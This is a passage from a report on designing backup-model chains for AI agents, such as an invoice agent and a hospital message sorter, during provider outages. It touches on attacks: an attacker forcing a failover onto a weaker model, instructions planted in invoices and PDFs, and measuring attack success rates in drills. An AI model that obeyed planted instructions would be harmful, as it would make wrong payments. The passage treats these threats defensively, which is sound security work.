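Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status updates, lists seven Claude models that failed on September 3: Mythos 5.1 and 5, Fable 5.1 and 5, and Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.6. It lists no Sonnet or Haiku models, so the invoice agent would have lost its primary and first backup, then presumably continued on Sonnet 5. Sol may have been available too, because OpenAI's incident affected ChatGPT and Codex but not the API that other companies' agents use, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

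Fable 5.1 recovered before Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the models that take over its flagged cybersecurity and biology requests. For about 50 minutes, an agent on Fable 5.1 could have had a working primary model while both safety fallbacks were still returning errors.

Other incidents affected more of a provider's models:

- On September 18, 2025, every Claude model except Sonnet 4.0 had problems, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025).
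- On June 16, 2026, all Sonnet and Opus models returned errors, as Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records. The error rate was only around 10%, so a few retries would usually have worked without any failover.
- On July 23, 2026, a network fault at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and the API, according to OpenAI (2026).
- Two days later, a faulty configuration update at OpenAI disrupted the same three products by breaking an internal service that handled logins, among other things. OpenAI (2026) put the disruption at about an hour and a half in total.

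A backup from the same provider is of little use if customers can't log in. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services, which suggests that such shared faults matter a great deal.

A firm can sometimes get both robustness and independence by running the same model on another company's cloud, as Salesforce does. If another cloud offers the exact version of Opus 5 that the invoice agent uses, that copy should be the agent's first backup. With the same filters, the backup could keep the same permissions. A second copy doesn't help if the fault is in the model itself or a government orders the model's withdrawal.

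### Putting the robust backup first

The order of a chain hardly affects how often the agent has to stop, because it stops only if every backup is unavailable. The order does affect how long each backup runs. At 99.4% availability, Claude would be down for about 53 hours a year. Suppose Sonnet 5 works during half of that time and Sol during all of it. If Sol comes first, it runs for all 53 hours. If Sonnet 5 comes first, Sol runs for only about 26. The agent works the same number of hours either way, except for the few seconds it takes to find out that Sonnet 5 isn't responding.

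Deciding whether to include Sol at all is harder, because an attacker who can disable every Claude model can force the agent onto it. Sol therefore has to meet the floor by itself, however far down the chain it is, and it does if it only writes drafts. On the invented figures from the cost comparison, drafting with Sol costs $46 an hour and stopping costs $100, so using Sol for those 26 hours saves the firm about $1,400 a year.

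If the task required the backup to release payments, neither Sonnet 5 nor Sol would meet the minimum standard, and the agent would have to stop for all 53 hours. Independence matters more for the hospital, because every hour without message sorting puts patients at risk. Its second backup therefore runs on the hospital's own computers, even though it misses more of the urgent messages.

### Scores that go out of date

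One objection to a robustness floor is that the scores it relies on soon go out of date. Providers release new models every few months, and the model that a name such as Sol or "sonnet" refers to can change.

A firm can tie each backup's test score to an exact model version and give the score an expiry date. When the score expires or the version changes, the backup is limited to the narrowest permission set until someone tests it again. If the provider doesn't reveal when it updates a model, the firm has to rely on the expiry date alone.

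Testing against a loose limit takes fairly few scenarios. If a backup's true attack success rate were 25%, it would resist 11 separate attackers in a row only 4% of the time, since 0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.04. So if no attack succeeds in 11 realistic scenarios with 15 attempts each, the firm has good evidence that the rate is below 25%. For the 3% limit, it would need 99 such scenarios. Restricting a backup's permissions, which allows a looser limit, therefore also makes it easier to keep the scores current. But a backup whose rate is only slightly below the limit will usually fail such a short test, so the firm would need a longer one to approve it.

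### Frequent stops and workarounds

A strict floor can also exclude every backup, so the agent stops in every outage. For an agent on Claude, that could mean 53 hours of downtime a year. But a backup that fails the floor for one permission set can still qualify for a narrower one, so the agent usually loses some functions before it stops completely. The firm can also improve the protections around a backup. Anthropic's filters, for example, stopped nearly all browser attacks on Opus 4.8, which would let the model meet a much stricter floor. The firm shouldn't lower the floor during an outage, when decision-makers are under pressure to restore service.

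When an agent stops, staff may also be tempted to find their own backup. A clerk with urgent invoices could paste them into a personal chatbot account and copy out the bank details it returns. The firm would then be using a model it hadn't tested, with no filter, no record and no control over the suppliers' data. People may have switched chatbots in a similar way on September 3. Some users on X suggested that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but this is speculation, and OpenAI blamed a routing error.

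The best remedy is to give people an approved way to do the urgent part of the work. The invoice agent's stop procedure already includes paying urgent invoices by hand. The firm should measure how long this takes, because if it takes all evening, the clerk will still be tempted to use another tool. The firm can also set the payment system to refuse any account number that isn't on file, whichever tool the clerk used.

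### Ordering backups after a safety block

Anthropic's safety fallback deliberately switches to a less capable model, while this procedure puts the more capable of two equally robust backups first. A firm can follow both by treating the provider's choice as a limit on which backups it may use. After a cybersecurity block on Fable 5.1, Anthropic's apps switch to Opus 4.8, so the agent skips Sonnet 5 and Sol. Opus 4.8 must still meet the firm's robustness floor for the agent's permissions. If it falls short under every permission set, the agent sets the flagged item aside or stops.

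The minimum standard for backup models still matters after a classifier blocks a request, because the person who wrote the text that triggered it may also have planted an instruction in the next PDF.

### Failover drills

In a failover drill, a firm deliberately removes the primary model to see what happens. Ticong suggests that employees should be able to finish the same task on the backup without requesting new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers. This tests continuity, but when an agent's backup is weaker, the drill should also test whether the restrictions work.

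Some failover drills never test the backup. LiteLLM used to let developers simulate a failure by adding a flag to a request, but since version 1.85.0 its gateway removes the flag and processes the request normally. An old test script would therefore get a good answer from the primary model, which a careless reader would take as proof that the backup works. LiteLLM now recommends causing a real provider error outside the live system. The gateway's log then shows whether the backup answered.

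The drill should interrupt a task partway through, because many problems appear only then. When LiteLLM switches to another provider, it drops encrypted reasoning that the new model can't read, though for one type of request it keeps a readable summary. LiteLLM also warns developers not to assume that a backup can smoothly restart an answer after the application has used part of it.

The chain's timing also needs testing. LiteLLM's example configuration allows each model up to four ten-second calls. A primary and two backups could therefore take two minutes to fail, in which case an application that gives up after one minute would never reach the second backup.

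For the invoice agent, a drill could measure the following:

| Measurement | How to test it | Result the firm wants |
|---|---|---|
| Model that took over | Compare the log with the planned chain | The first eligible backup |
| Permissions | Have the backup attempt a test payment | The payment tool refuses it |
| Planted instructions | Put some in new invoices and some in the history | No wrong payment or false draft gets through |
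| Unfinished work | Cut off the primary just after it sends an order | Every test invoice paid exactly once |
| Notice to staff | Hold the drill on a Friday evening | A named person responds within 30 minutes |
| Manual work | Time how long staff take to pay the urgent invoices | All paid before they are due |
| Workarounds | Ask staff afterwards which tools they used | Only approved ones |

One drill should bring the primary back and then remove it again. Both of OpenAI's July outages had two phases. On July 23, services recovered at 11:16 a.m. Pacific time, but then an infrastructure provider's automatic protection against attacks caused a second disruption that lasted until about 2:26 p.m. An agent that returned to its primary at the first sign of recovery would have had to switch to a backup twice. The firm should count the handovers and check that the time limit didn't restart.

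Another drill should make every model unavailable, as could have happened on September 3 to a firm that relied on chat products from all three companies. The agent should then reach its defined stop instead of retrying forever. In the hospital's version, staff can add invented messages about urgent symptoms to a copy of the queue and time how long nurses take to open them, first with the backup sorting the queue and then without it. The backup belongs in the chain only if it shortens the wait.
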